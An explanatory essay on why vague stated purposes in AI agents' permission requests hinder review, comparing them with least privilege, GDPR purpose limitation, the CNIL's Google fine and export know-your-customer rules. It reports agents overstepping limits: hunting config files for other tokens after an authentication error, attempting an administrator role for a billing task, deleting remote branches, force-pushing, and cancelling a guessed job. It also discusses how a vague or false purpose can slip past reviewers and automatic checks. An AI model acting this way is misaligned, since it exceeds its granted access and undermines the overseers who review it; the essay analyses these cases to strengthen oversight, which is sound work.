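# Vague Stated Purposes as a Warning Sign in AI Agents' Permission Requests

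## Permission requests by AI agents and the reasons attached to them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands, read and edit files, or send messages. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. When its task seems to need permissions it lacks, the agent can request them. Such a permission request might be for network access, a new account, a wider role in a company's cloud system, or permission to run one command outside the agent's usual confines. The agent often gives a reason, which may be precise ("to download the library that this program needs") or so general that it would suit almost any use of the access ("to complete the task"). The reviewer, the person or model that approves or denies the request, has to decide how much weight to give the reason.

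### How an agent works and what limits it

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In the paper's example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software around the model, called the runtime, gives it the user's message and a description of the available tools. The model writes a next step, such as a call to a weather service. The runtime makes the call and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before writing another step. This repeats until the spreadsheet is done.

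The model only produces text that names a tool, and the runtime either acts on that text or refuses to. Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core program that decides which requests go through. The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, explaining that instructions to the model shape what it tries to do, but the surrounding software enforces the permission rules.

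Those rules take several forms. One is a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can write only within the current workspace and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Slides from UT Austin summarize the sandbox and the approval policy as two questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

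Cloud services, where companies rent servers and databases, grant access through account roles, which are named sets of permissions. A billing viewer can read invoices, while an administrator can typically change or delete nearly everything and give roles to others. An agent that runs under an account can do whatever the account's role allows.

Access tokens do a similar job for services such as email and calendars. A token is a digital key that lets a program into a service without the user's password. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) gives the example of Alice, who wants an agent to check her email and copy events into her calendar. If she gives the agent her full credentials, it could also delete her email. OAuth, a widely used authorisation protocol, avoids this by limiting a program to certain "scopes", each covering a set of operations.

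### What happens at the boundary

Suppose Codex is repairing a program and needs a library from the internet, but the sandbox blocks the download. The agent can propose to run it outside the sandbox. One change to Codex's source code, *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, requires the agent to mark the command as needing escalated permissions and explain why in one short sentence. The runtime holds the command and sends the request to the user or, if the user has chosen this, to a second model for review. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists possible answers, including accepting once, accepting for the rest of the session, declining, and accepting with a change to the standing rules.

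If the reviewing model approves the request, the command runs. This is an escalation, because the agent has gained access or capability beyond what it had before. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, if the model refuses, it gives its reasons, and the agent must look for a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Most actions need no approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval.

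Zhu and colleagues found four patterns in when products ask for confirmation: before every tool call, before risky actions only, once at the start, or never. Anyone who has connected Gmail to a chatbot has seen the single confirmation, where the user approves a fixed set of permissions and later calls go through without further questions. There may be no task yet when the user approves, so any reason on the screen can only be general.

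An agent can also act without asking for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that ran into an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A rule about stated reasons does not apply in such a case, because the agent made no request.

### A request taken apart

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes three actions that an automatic check stopped inside the company. In one, Claude was asked to provision read-only billing access but tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control over the entire account. The check caught the mismatch between the access Claude was told to provision and the access the role would have given.

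The check intercepted an attempted action, and Anthropic does not report that Claude asked anyone first. But the attempt has the same parts as a permission request, and the case is simple enough to analyze.

| Part | Meaning | In the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent wants to do | Grant a cloud role |
| Resource | What the permission would reach | The whole account; the task concerned billing |
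| Breadth | How much the permission would allow there | Full control; the task called for reading |
| Duration | How long the permission would last | Not reported |
| Stated purpose | What the requester says the access is for | Not reported |
| Beneficiary | The person or body for whose sake the access is to be used | Not reported |

The scope of a permission consists of its resource, breadth and duration. A reviewer can read these, and the action, from the request or from the system it would change. When Codex asks for network access, for example, the request names the host it would connect to. A Claude Code prompt shows the command and lets the reviewer approve it once or opt out of future prompts for commands of that form, so the reviewer rather than the agent sets the duration. According to Anthropic, a saved approval for a shell command carries over to future sessions in the same code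 repository, while an approval to modify files lapses when the session ends.

Reading these parts can take some work. A reviewer has to know what powers a role contains, and the text of a command can mislead. Anthropic warns that a rule meant to limit a download tool to GitHub addresses may miss a link that redirects there from elsewhere. But a reviewer can still find the facts, which do not depend on the agent's honesty. An administrator role, for example, carries the same powers whatever the agent writes about it.

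The stated purpose and the beneficiary differ from the rest of the request because they concern what will happen after approval. A reviewer can compare them with the principal's instructions when those are clear. Otherwise, the reviewer has to rely on the explanation given by the agent seeking access. Trębacz and colleagues note that the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

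Current products require little explanation in permission requests. OpenAI's list of fields for a command approval includes an optional "reason" but no field for a beneficiary. That gap may hardly matter in a tool with a single user, who is presumably the beneficiary. OpenAI's *Hooks*, which covers scripts that can intercept such requests, lists a human-readable reason with the proviso "when Codex has one". Even when there is a reason, it may add nothing. In a sample request in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex code, the "reason" is a question about whether the user wants to allow the creation of a certain file outside the workspace, which only restates the action. Claude Code's sample prompt has the description "Run the test suite" above the command, which helps a reader who does not know the command but does not explain why the agent wants to run the tests now.

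### Why least privilege needs a purpose

Security engineers judge the scope of a permission by the principle of least privilege, under which a user or program should get only the access its task needs. Full administrative control is far too much for reading invoices but perhaps about right for rebuilding an account after a break-in. Nobody can tell whether a permission is too broad until someone names the task.

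A vaguely stated task does little to limit the permissions an agent can justify. If the task is "cloud operations", nearly every administrator permission serves some part of it, so even the broadest role passes a check of whether the permissions fit the task.

In MiniScope, a system that Zhu and colleagues built, the permissions requested depend on the agent's plan, which is in effect a list of the tool calls that the task requires. MiniScope computes the least sensitive set of permissions that covers all those calls, then prompts the user to approve any that are missing. It counts a group of permissions as more sensitive if the group supports more tools, and it finds the set with integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices. The result is exact for that plan, but the plan comes from an agent that MiniScope's designers explicitly do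 not trust. A needless step in the plan would presumably lead to a needless permission unless the user noticed.

An administrator can also set narrow limits in advance. Codex's permission profiles, described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, do this by combining rules about files with rules about network destinations. But nobody knows at the outset exactly what steps an agent will take. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), lists as open questions how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed" and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A purpose stated at the time of the request would partly answer both, since it conveys an intent and names a task to measure the permission against.

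An agent may request more access than it needs without bad intent. Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the smallest sufficient permissions for given tasks. Proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality, and open-source models reached 20–34%. Those results are from December 2025, and newer models may well do better. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions by agents. The agent may be overeager and take more initiative than the user would approve. It may honestly misjudge what an action will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent read, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not see in practice at the time. Any of these could lead an agent to request an administrator role when a billing role would be enough.

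### Three invented reasons

Suppose Claude had asked for the administrator role and given a reason. The three reasons below, including their details, are invented.

- Empty: "I need the administrator role to continue."
- Vague: "This access will help me manage the cloud account and support the team."
- Specific: "I need to read the October invoices so that the finance department can check them against its budget. I will change nothing, and I need the access until Friday."

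The empty reason repeats the request. It leaves the reviewer with the role, its powers and whatever the principal originally asked for.

The vague purpose sounds more like a reason, but creating new users, deleting a database and copying customer records could all count as managing the account. A reviewer cannot use it to judge whether a role with fewer permissions would be enough, or to check later whether the agent kept to it. "The team" could also mean anyone in the organization.

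The specific reason gives the reviewer things to check before approving the request. Reading invoices requires only a billing viewer role, so the reviewer can refuse the administrator role and offer the smaller one. The reviewer can also ask the finance department whether anyone is waiting for the October invoices. Afterwards, the reviewer can check the access log for anything that contradicts the stated reason, such as changes to the account, activity outside billing, or use after Friday. Even a specific reason can still be mistaken or a deliberate lie.

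In the real case, the check needed no reason from Claude because the instruction had already specified read-only billing access. A stated purpose matters more when the instruction is less specific. If the principal had written "sort out our cloud costs", Claude would have had to work out that it needed a role, and a reviewer would have had much less to compare that role with.

### Two questions

A vague reason would be a warning sign if vague reasons were more common in bad requests than in good ones. That is plausible, since an agent with no specific need for the access has none to state. But harmless requests can also come with poor reasons, like the one in *Agent IDE* for permission to create an empty test file. No published study appears to have measured the difference directly for agents, so the case for or against has to rest on related evidence.

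Whether agents should have to name a specific purpose and a beneficiary is a policy question that the evidence on vagueness does not settle by itself. Such a requirement could be worth having even if vague reasons did not predict bad requests, because a specific purpose gives the reviewer something to check. But if vague reasons are currently a sign of bad requests, the requirement could remove that sign, because agents may learn to write a good reason every time. A stated reason also helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do scrutinise some of what an agent proposes.

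## What makes a purpose specific, and how data protection law draws the line

A purpose is specific if it rules some actions out. "To improve the customer experience" rules out very little, since an agent with access to a company's support mailbox could do almost anything there and still fit the description. European regulators have long dealt with wording like this because data protection law requires organisations to state the purposes for which they collect personal data. Their decisions concern organisations rather than agents, but telling a specific purpose from a vague one is much the same problem for both.

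### What a purpose rules out

One way to judge a stated purpose is to list what the requester could do with the access and then mark the uses the purpose would cover. In the invented example below, an agent tasked with counting how many customers asked for refunds in November requests permission to read a support mailbox.

| Possible use of the mailbox | Fits "to improve the customer experience"? | Fits "to count November's refund requests for the support manager"? | Does the task need it? |
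|---|---|---|---|
| Count the refund requests from November | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read complaints from earlier years | Yes | No | No |
| Rank customers by how often they complain | Yes | No | No |
| Train a chatbot on customers' messages | Yes | No | No |
| Collect addresses for a sales campaign | Arguably | No | No |
| Send the messages to an outside analytics firm | Arguably | No | No |

The vague purpose fits every use on the list, though a couple of them awkwardly, while the specific purpose fits only the use the task needs.

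The same comparison can be made with sets. Let A be all the uses that the access allows, P the uses in A that fit the stated purpose, and T the uses that the task needs. The purpose is vague when P is nearly as large as A. It is specific enough when P contains T but leaves out the uses that would worry a reviewer. The agent's stated purpose does not support uses in A that fall outside P. The reviewer can remove these from the permission or, if the system does not allow such fine restrictions, check the log for them afterwards. If P includes uses outside T, the agent has described its purpose more broadly than its task.

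Nobody can list every possible use, and counting them would be a poor measure anyway. "For any purpose except deleting messages" rules out one serious harm but is still vague. A reviewer might instead think of the few most likely and most harmful uses, and check whether the stated purpose excludes the harmful ones.

Whether a stated purpose is too vague also depends on the access requested. "To finish the task" is far too vague a reason for requesting an administrator role, because it rules out almost none of the many actions the role allows. It is no more specific as a reason for creating one empty file, but that permission allows little that would need ruling out. A reviewer therefore needs a more specific purpose when the permission is broader.

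### Broad, ambiguous, missing and false purposes

People often call a purpose vague when it has a different problem, or no problem at all. "Back up every file nightly to this server" is broad, since it covers all the files and has no end date. But it is still specific, because it rules out changing the files, searching them for passwords and sending them to a different server. A reviewer might still refuse the request, perhaps because some of the files are too sensitive to copy, but would know exactly what they were refusing.

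An ambiguous purpose has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be specific. If an agent at a software company asks for network access "to update the client", it could mean installing a new version of a program or sending news to a customer. One question settles the matter. Asking what an agent means by "supporting the team" is less likely to help, because the phrase has no definite meanings to choose between. (Philosophers of language use "vague" more narrowly, for words with borderline cases, such as "old" or "tall". A purpose can be vague in the sense used here without containing any such word.)

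A request has no stated purpose if the agent leaves the reason blank or only restates the action, as in "I need to read the mailbox to read the messages". This may be harmless when the context makes the purpose clear, for example when a user has just asked for the tests and the agent asks to run them.

A false purpose can be precise. The agent with access to the mailbox might say that it will count November's refund requests, but then copy the customers' addresses into a sales list. Reviewers couldn't detect this from the wording, but they could from the log, because copying addresses is inconsistent with the stated purpose. Almost anything the agent did would be consistent with "to improve the customer experience", so a requester who wants to avoid being caught has some reason to prefer the vague version.

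### Whose vagueness it is

A vague reason can originate with the user rather than the agent. Anthropic gives an example adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, a branch is a separate line of work. A local branch is on one person's computer, while a remote branch is on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says the automatic check in Claude Code would block this action because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

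The user's request to "clean up old branches" left at least three things open. "Old" has no clear cut-off. "Branches" could mean local ones, remote ones or both. "Clean up" could mean deleting branches or listing the stale ones for someone to decide on. Anthropic does not report that the agent gave a reason for the deletion. If a reviewer had asked for one, the agent could have truthfully answered that it was cleaning up old branches as the user had requested, and it had no more specific purpose to give.

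A reviewer who receives a vague reason should therefore look at the instruction behind it. If the instruction is vague too, the reviewer should ask the principal to clarify it, since pressing the agent for a better reason may only produce a guess. But if the user wrote "delete my local branches that were merged before June" and the agent requests access for "repository maintenance", the principal supplied a specific purpose and the agent left it out.

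Agents can also fill gaps in an instruction without telling anyone. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared group of machines. The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the closest matching name, and tried to delete it. It may not have been the job the user meant, and it could have belonged to someone else. If the agent had requested permission "to cancel this job, as the user asked", naming the job, the reason would have looked specific even though the agent had guessed which job to cancel.

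In such cases, Anthropic's check is supposed to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, but this rule is hard to apply. Anthropic quotes another instruction, "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposal to merge changes into shared code), which an agent took as a reason to force-push, overwriting the recorded history of a branch. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Vague instructions are a problem for the check as well as the agent, because a request to clean up can seem to authorise almost any tidying.

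### The wording of the GDPR

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not then process the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. This principle is called purpose limitation. The wording comes from a 1995 directive, and the most useful official commentary on it, *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), predates the GDPR. The Opinion was issued by the Article 29 Working Party, an independent European advisory body on data protection.

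The rule binds organisations only when they handle personal data, so it would be relevant to an agent's request to read customers' emails but normally not to a request to restart a server. An organisation with a vague purpose can break the rule even if it treats the data impeccably, so the rule's existence is not evidence that vague purposes go with bad conduct. The rule is useful here because regulators have had to distinguish between specific and vague purposes.

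For a purpose to be "specified", according to the Working Party, its description must be detailed enough for people to tell which kinds of processing it covers and which it excludes. Phrases such as "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" will usually fail this test without more detail, because each names a field of activity but not what the organisation will do in it. The organisation must settle the purpose by the time it collects the data and be able to show that it did so.

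How much detail a stated purpose needs depends on the situation. The Working Party contrasted a shop that posts a printed catalogue to its 200 customers once a year with a large online retailer that analyses its customers' behaviour to target offers at them. The shop need only tell customers that it will use their details only to send the catalogue and will not share them. The retailer must give much more detail, including the criteria it uses to profile people.

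A longer description does not necessarily make a purpose more specific. The Working Party warned that a detailed description can be counterproductive if it consists of legalistic disclaimers. In its example of a bank's terms and conditions, it accepted "providing the financial services requested" as clear enough for most clients. But it found the bank's further purposes, such as preventing fraud and telling clients about other services, too general to be usefully specific.

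An "explicit" purpose is one that the organisation has expressed in a way that everyone concerned will understand alike, including its own staff, the regulators and the people whose data it holds. The German and Hungarian versions of the 1995 directive use words that mean "unambiguous", which emphasises the result rather than the act of stating the purpose. This requirement deals mainly with unstated and ambiguous purposes. The Working Party accepted that if context and custom make the purpose clear to everyone, the organisation may need to express only its essential elements.

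"Legitimate" means in accordance with the law in the broadest sense, including employment law, consumer law and the ban on discrimination. A purpose can be specific but not legitimate. In one of the Working Party's examples, a business uses loyalty card data to charge white customers more than Asian customers, and hides the practice in personalised discount coupons. It tells customers only that "loyalty card data may be used for marketing purposes". This is not obviously false, since discount coupons are a kind of marketing, but it is vague enough to hide the business's specific, illegal purpose.

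The Working Party also said that an organisation does not gain the right to use data as it pleases when its stated purpose is absent, inconsistent or untrue. Regulators have to reconstruct the actual purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably have expected. They can use the published purpose as the main indicator of what the organisation is doing, but need not take it at face value. Similarly, if a reviewer approves an agent's request whose stated purpose fits every use, the agent should not be able to treat the approval as covering every use.

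When the stated purpose is specific, people can see when an organisation has departed from it. The Working Party described a bus company that makes its drivers blow into a breathalyser before each shift. The company tells them this is to check for alcohol, but secretly uses the recorded times to find out who arrived late. The Working Party considered this a strong sign of incompatible use, since punctuality has nothing to do with alcohol. If the company had announced the purpose as "staff management", the drivers would have had much weaker grounds to object.

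### From the purpose to the amount of data

The next provision in the GDPR, Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. This principle, data minimisation, depends on a stated purpose just as least privilege depends on a named task. An agent counting November's refund requests needs to read that month's messages and perhaps to recognise duplicates, but it does not need messages from earlier years. If the purpose is to improve the customer experience, no one could confidently rule out any message as unnecessary.

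An organisation with several purposes has to apply the test to each one separately. The Working Party pointed out that data relevant to one purpose may be excessive for another, even a related one. For example, an agent that needs customers' addresses to send refunds does not necessarily need them to count refund requests.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the British version of the GDPR. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on AI agents, the ICO also describes managing agents' access to personal information as equivalent to the principle of least privilege. It says organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and that they need a justifiable reason for the agent to use it.

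Data minimisation limits data in proportion to the purpose, so a wider purpose permits more data. A company that set out "to build a complete record of every customer's dealings with us" would have a fairly specific purpose, yet almost every message in the mailbox would be necessary for it. Similarly, an agent with an overambitious plan could justify a very wide permission step by step. Neither data minimisation nor least privilege determines whether the purpose itself is acceptable, so someone has to judge that separately.

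### The decision against Google

In *Délibération n°SAN-2019-001 du 21 janvier 2019* (2019), France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million in a case that shows how a regulator judges vague wording. Two campaign groups, None Of Your Business (noyb) and La Quadrature du Net, had complained on behalf of almost 10,000 people in May 2018, within days of the GDPR taking effect. That September the CNIL examined the steps for creating a Google account while setting up an Android phone, and the documents Google presented along the way.

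Google described its purposes as offering personalised services (including content and advertisements), keeping its products secure, and providing and developing services. The CNIL found these descriptions too generic. It also objected to the vagueness of Google's statement that it used the information it collected to improve its services for all users. That statement closely resembles "improving users' experience", the Working Party's example from six years earlier.

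The CNIL judged the wording against what Google did with the data. At least twenty services could be involved, and the data included browsing history, app use, location and contacts, along with interests that Google inferred from people's activity. Combined, such data can reveal a great deal about someone's habits, opinions and movements. The same wording might have been adequate for a small shop, but the CNIL concluded that users could not gauge the extent of Google's processing from the purposes the company had described.

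Google pointed out that users could see and change what it did with their data through tools such as a privacy check-up and a dashboard. The CNIL accepted that these tools helped to some extent, but users could reach them only after creating an account, and Google had to provide the information when it obtained the data. An agent that writes a full report of its work after using a permission has the same problem. The report may help an auditor, but it comes too late for the person who had to decide on the request.

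Google challenged the fine before France's highest administrative court, the Council of State (2020), which upheld it. The court agreed that the first level of information was too general given the scale and intrusiveness of the processing. It also singled out a document in which Google said it might keep certain data "for long periods for specific reasons", without identifying the data or the reasons. Although the phrase includes the word "specific", it does not rule out any reason for keeping data.

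Both the CNIL and the court recognised that too much detail on the first screen would put users off or make the information less clear. They wanted Google to give an overview that showed users the scale of the processing, with the rest easy to find. But users had to take five actions to reach the company's full account of personalised advertising, and the details of how long Google kept data were behind a link on page 68 of its privacy rules.

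The CNIL based its decision on breaches of the duty to inform people (Articles 12 and 13) and the rules on consent (Article 6), rather than on Article 5(1)(b). The decision therefore shows when a description is too vague for its readers, which is slightly different from whether Google had settled its purposes internally. For a permission request, what matters is how clear the description is to the reviewer, who has nothing else to go on.

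According to the CNIL's English summary, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published as *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), consent is specific only if a person gives it separately for each purpose. Google had asked new users to agree to everything together, from personalised advertising to speech recognition. A user who connects an agent to an email account and approves all its permissions on one screen is in a similar position, although the agent may not yet have a particular purpose to ask about.

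### When nobody can settle the purpose in advance

The main objection to demanding specific purposes is that some work is open-ended. Researchers do not know which questions their data will raise, and the maker of a general-purpose agent does not know what people will ask it to do. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) makes a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems partly by their "intended purpose". It argues that developers cannot foresee an agent's intermediate steps, because the agent works them out as it goes along.

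A purpose can be specific without listing every step. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that an organisation can state an overall purpose and break it down into smaller ones. Processing a claim for a social benefit, for example, involves verifying the claimant's identity, checking eligibility and consulting other agencies' records. The overall purpose excludes a great deal, such as selling the claimant's details, even if nobody has listed the individual checks. The Working Party warned against using a single broad purpose to justify activities only remotely related to it.

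National population registers are a harder case, because governments use them for tasks as different as taxation, elections and military service. The laws behind them often include a broad clause allowing officials to use the information for any public task, which by itself would exclude very little. But the same laws also set out in detail who may have access, in what situations and for what purposes. A company could treat a general-purpose agent the same way, describing its role broadly and defining narrower purposes for each kind of access.

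An organisation can also present a purpose in layers, with a short statement first and the details behind it. One of the Working Party's examples is a website on which teenagers plan running routes. Routes are private by default. When a user saves one, the site asks whether to keep it private, share it with friends or make it public, and a warning sign next to the public option leads to an explanation of the risks. The user therefore makes the choice with an actual route in mind. Permission requests can also be made when the need arises. A developer may not know months ahead why an agent will need a database, but by the time the agent asks for it, there is normally a specific task and a next step.

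Sometimes even the next step is exploratory. An agent looking for the cause of a fault cannot know in advance which file holds the answer, but it should still say what it is looking for. It can write, "I need to read the payment server's logs since Tuesday to find out why payments are failing. I will not change anything." That purpose excludes most of what the agent could do on the server.

The law also allows purposes to change within limits. Under Article 5(1)(b), later uses of the data must not be incompatible with the original purpose, which is a looser requirement than being identical to it. The Working Party set out four factors for judging compatibility:

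- how closely the new purpose is related to the original one
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, and what people would reasonably expect
- the nature of the data and the effect of the new use on people
- the safeguards that the organisation has put in place

The GDPR now contains a similar list in Article 6(4). The Working Party's examples illustrate the factors. A retailer that collects a customer's address for a weekly vegetable box can obviously use it for each week's delivery. When a government department keeps employees' security clearance certificates so that auditors can check its compliance, that is probably within the original purpose too, because the audit verifies that the clearances exist.

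A new use of data can be incompatible with the original purpose even when it is meant to help. In another example, a supermarket searches its loyalty card records for customers who buy a lot of alcohol or fatty food, and sends them health advice as part of a government campaign. The Working Party thought this was likely to be incompatible, because public health is not closely related to selling groceries and customers would not expect the supermarket to classify them in this way. It noted that the supermarket could have left leaflets in the shop or asked customers whether they wanted to take part. An agent makes much the same mistake when it uses access from one task to do something helpful that nobody requested, since it could usually ask first.

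The Working Party considered a more formal test, under which a regulator would compare the new use with the original wording. It rejected this partly because organisations would respond by drafting more legalistic purposes to leave themselves room. Reviewers of agents face a similar danger if they check only whether the action fits the words of the request, because a well-drafted vague reason will pass.

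Under a separate provision, further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the organisation has appropriate safeguards, such as removing names or otherwise making people harder to identify. People can also consent to certain areas of research under Recital 33 of the GDPR, because researchers often cannot fully identify their purpose when they collect data. Neither is a general licence. "Future research" remains one of the Working Party's examples of a vague purpose, and an area of research, such as the causes of a particular disease, still excludes many other uses.

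### The proposed changes to the GDPR

How much freedom this gives AI developers may depend on changes to the GDPR that the EU is negotiating as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the GDPR's operative provisions do not currently define research. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition that includes technological development and allows research to serve a commercial interest. It would also require research to contribute to knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society and follow ethical standards.

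Members of the European Parliament have since proposed conflicting amendments. Some would confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can count as research, while others would expressly exclude AI development. The two members in charge of the proposal also disagree. Aura Salla favours a definition modelled on the OECD's definition of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Wyber, writing from the standpoint of researchers and libraries, argues that a definition would give them more certainty than case-by-case decisions. It may, but a wide definition would also make "research" a less informative purpose, because it would exclude less.

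The member states' governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists streamlining AI training among their aims. The change has not become law. Negotiations on the final text were still ahead when Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* came out on 27 November.

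noyb, one of the groups that brought the complaint against Google, strongly criticises the governments' text in *AI*. It objects to an article that, on its reading, would automatically give companies a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI". The article concerns the legal ground for processing, which the Working Party treated as a separate requirement from a specified purpose, so a company might gain an easier legal ground and still have to state what it was doing with the data. But noyb's objection is also partly about vagueness. As a description of a purpose, "in the context of AI" would rule out little, especially now that so many products contain some AI.

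### Agents whose purposes are too wide

The ICO applies the requirement for specific purposes to agents. It lists as a new risk that organisations will set purposes "too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents". Its three examples of poorly implemented systems are those with no clear purposes, those connected to databases they do not need, and those without measures to secure access or to monitor and stop activity. Based on this, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advised its clients not to define a purpose too broadly just because an agent's capabilities are open-ended.

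According to the ICO, developing and using an agent involves several stages, and specifying a purpose for each helps the organisation understand the scope of what it is doing and show that it complies with the law. The ICO adds that developers can design agents to ask a person for permission when they need personal information. It also warns that agents may reuse information collected for a different purpose, and at least one benchmark now tests for this kind of breach. The organisation remains responsible throughout and cannot blame the agent, which has no legal standing of its own.

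The companies and other stakeholders that the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have. Many wanted users to choose at the outset which information an agent could reach for a specific purpose. Some suggested starting with little access and adding more as the agent proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents a wider range of information from the start, because context helps them perform better and personalise their results. That last argument is serious, but it also shows how a purpose becomes vague, because "more context will help" is true of nearly all information and nearly every task.

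Osmond and Jego reply that the ICO's concern is misplaced, because an agent's purpose cannot be too broad independently of its programming. In their view, the agent can do only what its instructions and tools allow, so if it reads personal data it does not need, the developer has failed to set up proper access controls and a sandbox. They think talk of the system's purposes distracts regulators from the developer's decisions.

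The critics are right that access settings enforce the limits on an agent. An agent with no connection to the customer database cannot misuse it, however vague its purpose. But they seem to read the ICO as claiming that an agent might spontaneously widen its own purpose, whereas the ICO's warning is about purposes that organisations set. The ICO also emphasises design, including the choice of data and tools that a system can access, so the two sides are closer than the criticism suggests.

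Their reply is also incomplete. To remove unnecessary access, a developer has to know what the agent needs, which depends on its purpose. Even carefully limited access can be used in different ways. An agent with permission to read November's support messages can count the refund requests or rank the customers by how much they complain. Some databases enforce declared purposes, but an ordinary read permission allows both uses. The manager who wanted the count can tell them apart only if someone has written down what the access was for.

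## Naming who benefits from the access

An agent that asks to read a support mailbox "to count November's refund requests for the support manager" names both a task and a person. The manager is the beneficiary, the person or body the agent would use the access to help. She is also the agent's principal, because she set the task. In simple cases one person usually has both roles, but the beneficiary and the principal are different people when someone asks an agent to help somebody else.

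### Five parties to one request

Suppose Nora asks her AI agent to apply for a care allowance for her father. The application needs his medical letters, which her brother Paul keeps in his cloud storage. The agent requests permission to open Paul's folder and send the letters to the council's benefits office. This request involves five parties.

| Role | In this case | What a reviewer can do with the name |
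|---|---|---|
| Requester, which asks for the access | Nora's agent | Limit or withdraw its permissions |
| Principal, who set the task | Nora | Ask whether she gave this instruction |
| Account owner, whose account the agent would use | Paul | Ask whether he agrees |
| Recipient, which would get the data | The benefits office | Check where the letters are going |
| Beneficiary, for whose sake the agent would use the access | Nora's father | Check whether the access would help him, and perhaps ask him |

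If the agent wrote only that it needed the folder "to help the family with some paperwork", Paul could not tell who would benefit. Nora might want the same letters to argue that their father is no longer fit to manage his own money, and Paul might feel very differently about allowing access for that purpose.

These roles are easy to confuse. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work together, defines a principal as whoever an agent acts for and answers to. The agent acts for Nora and answers to her. In a sense it also acts for her father, but it does not answer to him.

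Software often doesn't distinguish the requester from the account owner. If the agent logged in with Paul's password, the storage company's records would show Paul opening his own folder. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that investigators then cannot tell whether the person or the agent acted.

An agent can also confuse the party it serves with the party it is talking to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of Pine AI, a service that handles phone disputes, such as bill negotiations, for its users. The employee on the call may press the agent for information or concessions, but the agent is supposed to work for the user.

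### What exporters have to ask

Some US export rules apply only if a seller knows what its goods are for or who will use them, so a careless seller might prefer not to find out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers these rules, tries to close that loophole in its *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. Several of its red flags concern unclear answers about use and beneficiary:

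- a customer or purchasing agent who is "reluctant to offer information about the end-use of a product"
- a buyer who is "evasive or unclear" when asked whether the product will stay in the country or go abroad
- an order in which a "freight forwarding firm is listed as the product's final destination"
- an order for which "the ultimate owner or beneficiary is unknown"

A freight forwarder ships goods for other people, so it is unlikely to be the real customer. BIS illustrates the last flag with a distributor that orders chipmaking equipment but has no factory. Suppliers ordinarily customise such equipment for the end user. The distributor would not use it, so there must be an end user the seller has not identified.

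Without red flags, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about the end use, end user or destination, and then reconsider the sale in light of the answers. If the customer can explain the flag, the sale may go ahead. If the exporter still has concerns, it should drop the sale or send BIS the relevant information, for example in a licence application, and wait. An exporter that sells anyway risks a finding that it knew about a violation. BIS also warns firms not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use.

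A clear answer can also be a warning sign. BIS lists the case of a customer who says that some items are not for making advanced chips, although buyers typically use them exclusively or predominantly for that. The statement is specific enough for the exporter to see that it does not fit the order.

### What banks have to ask

Banks have a similar problem with companies that exist mainly to hold or move someone else's money. By law, they must look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. That person may not be the one who benefits, since someone can control a company for another person's sake.

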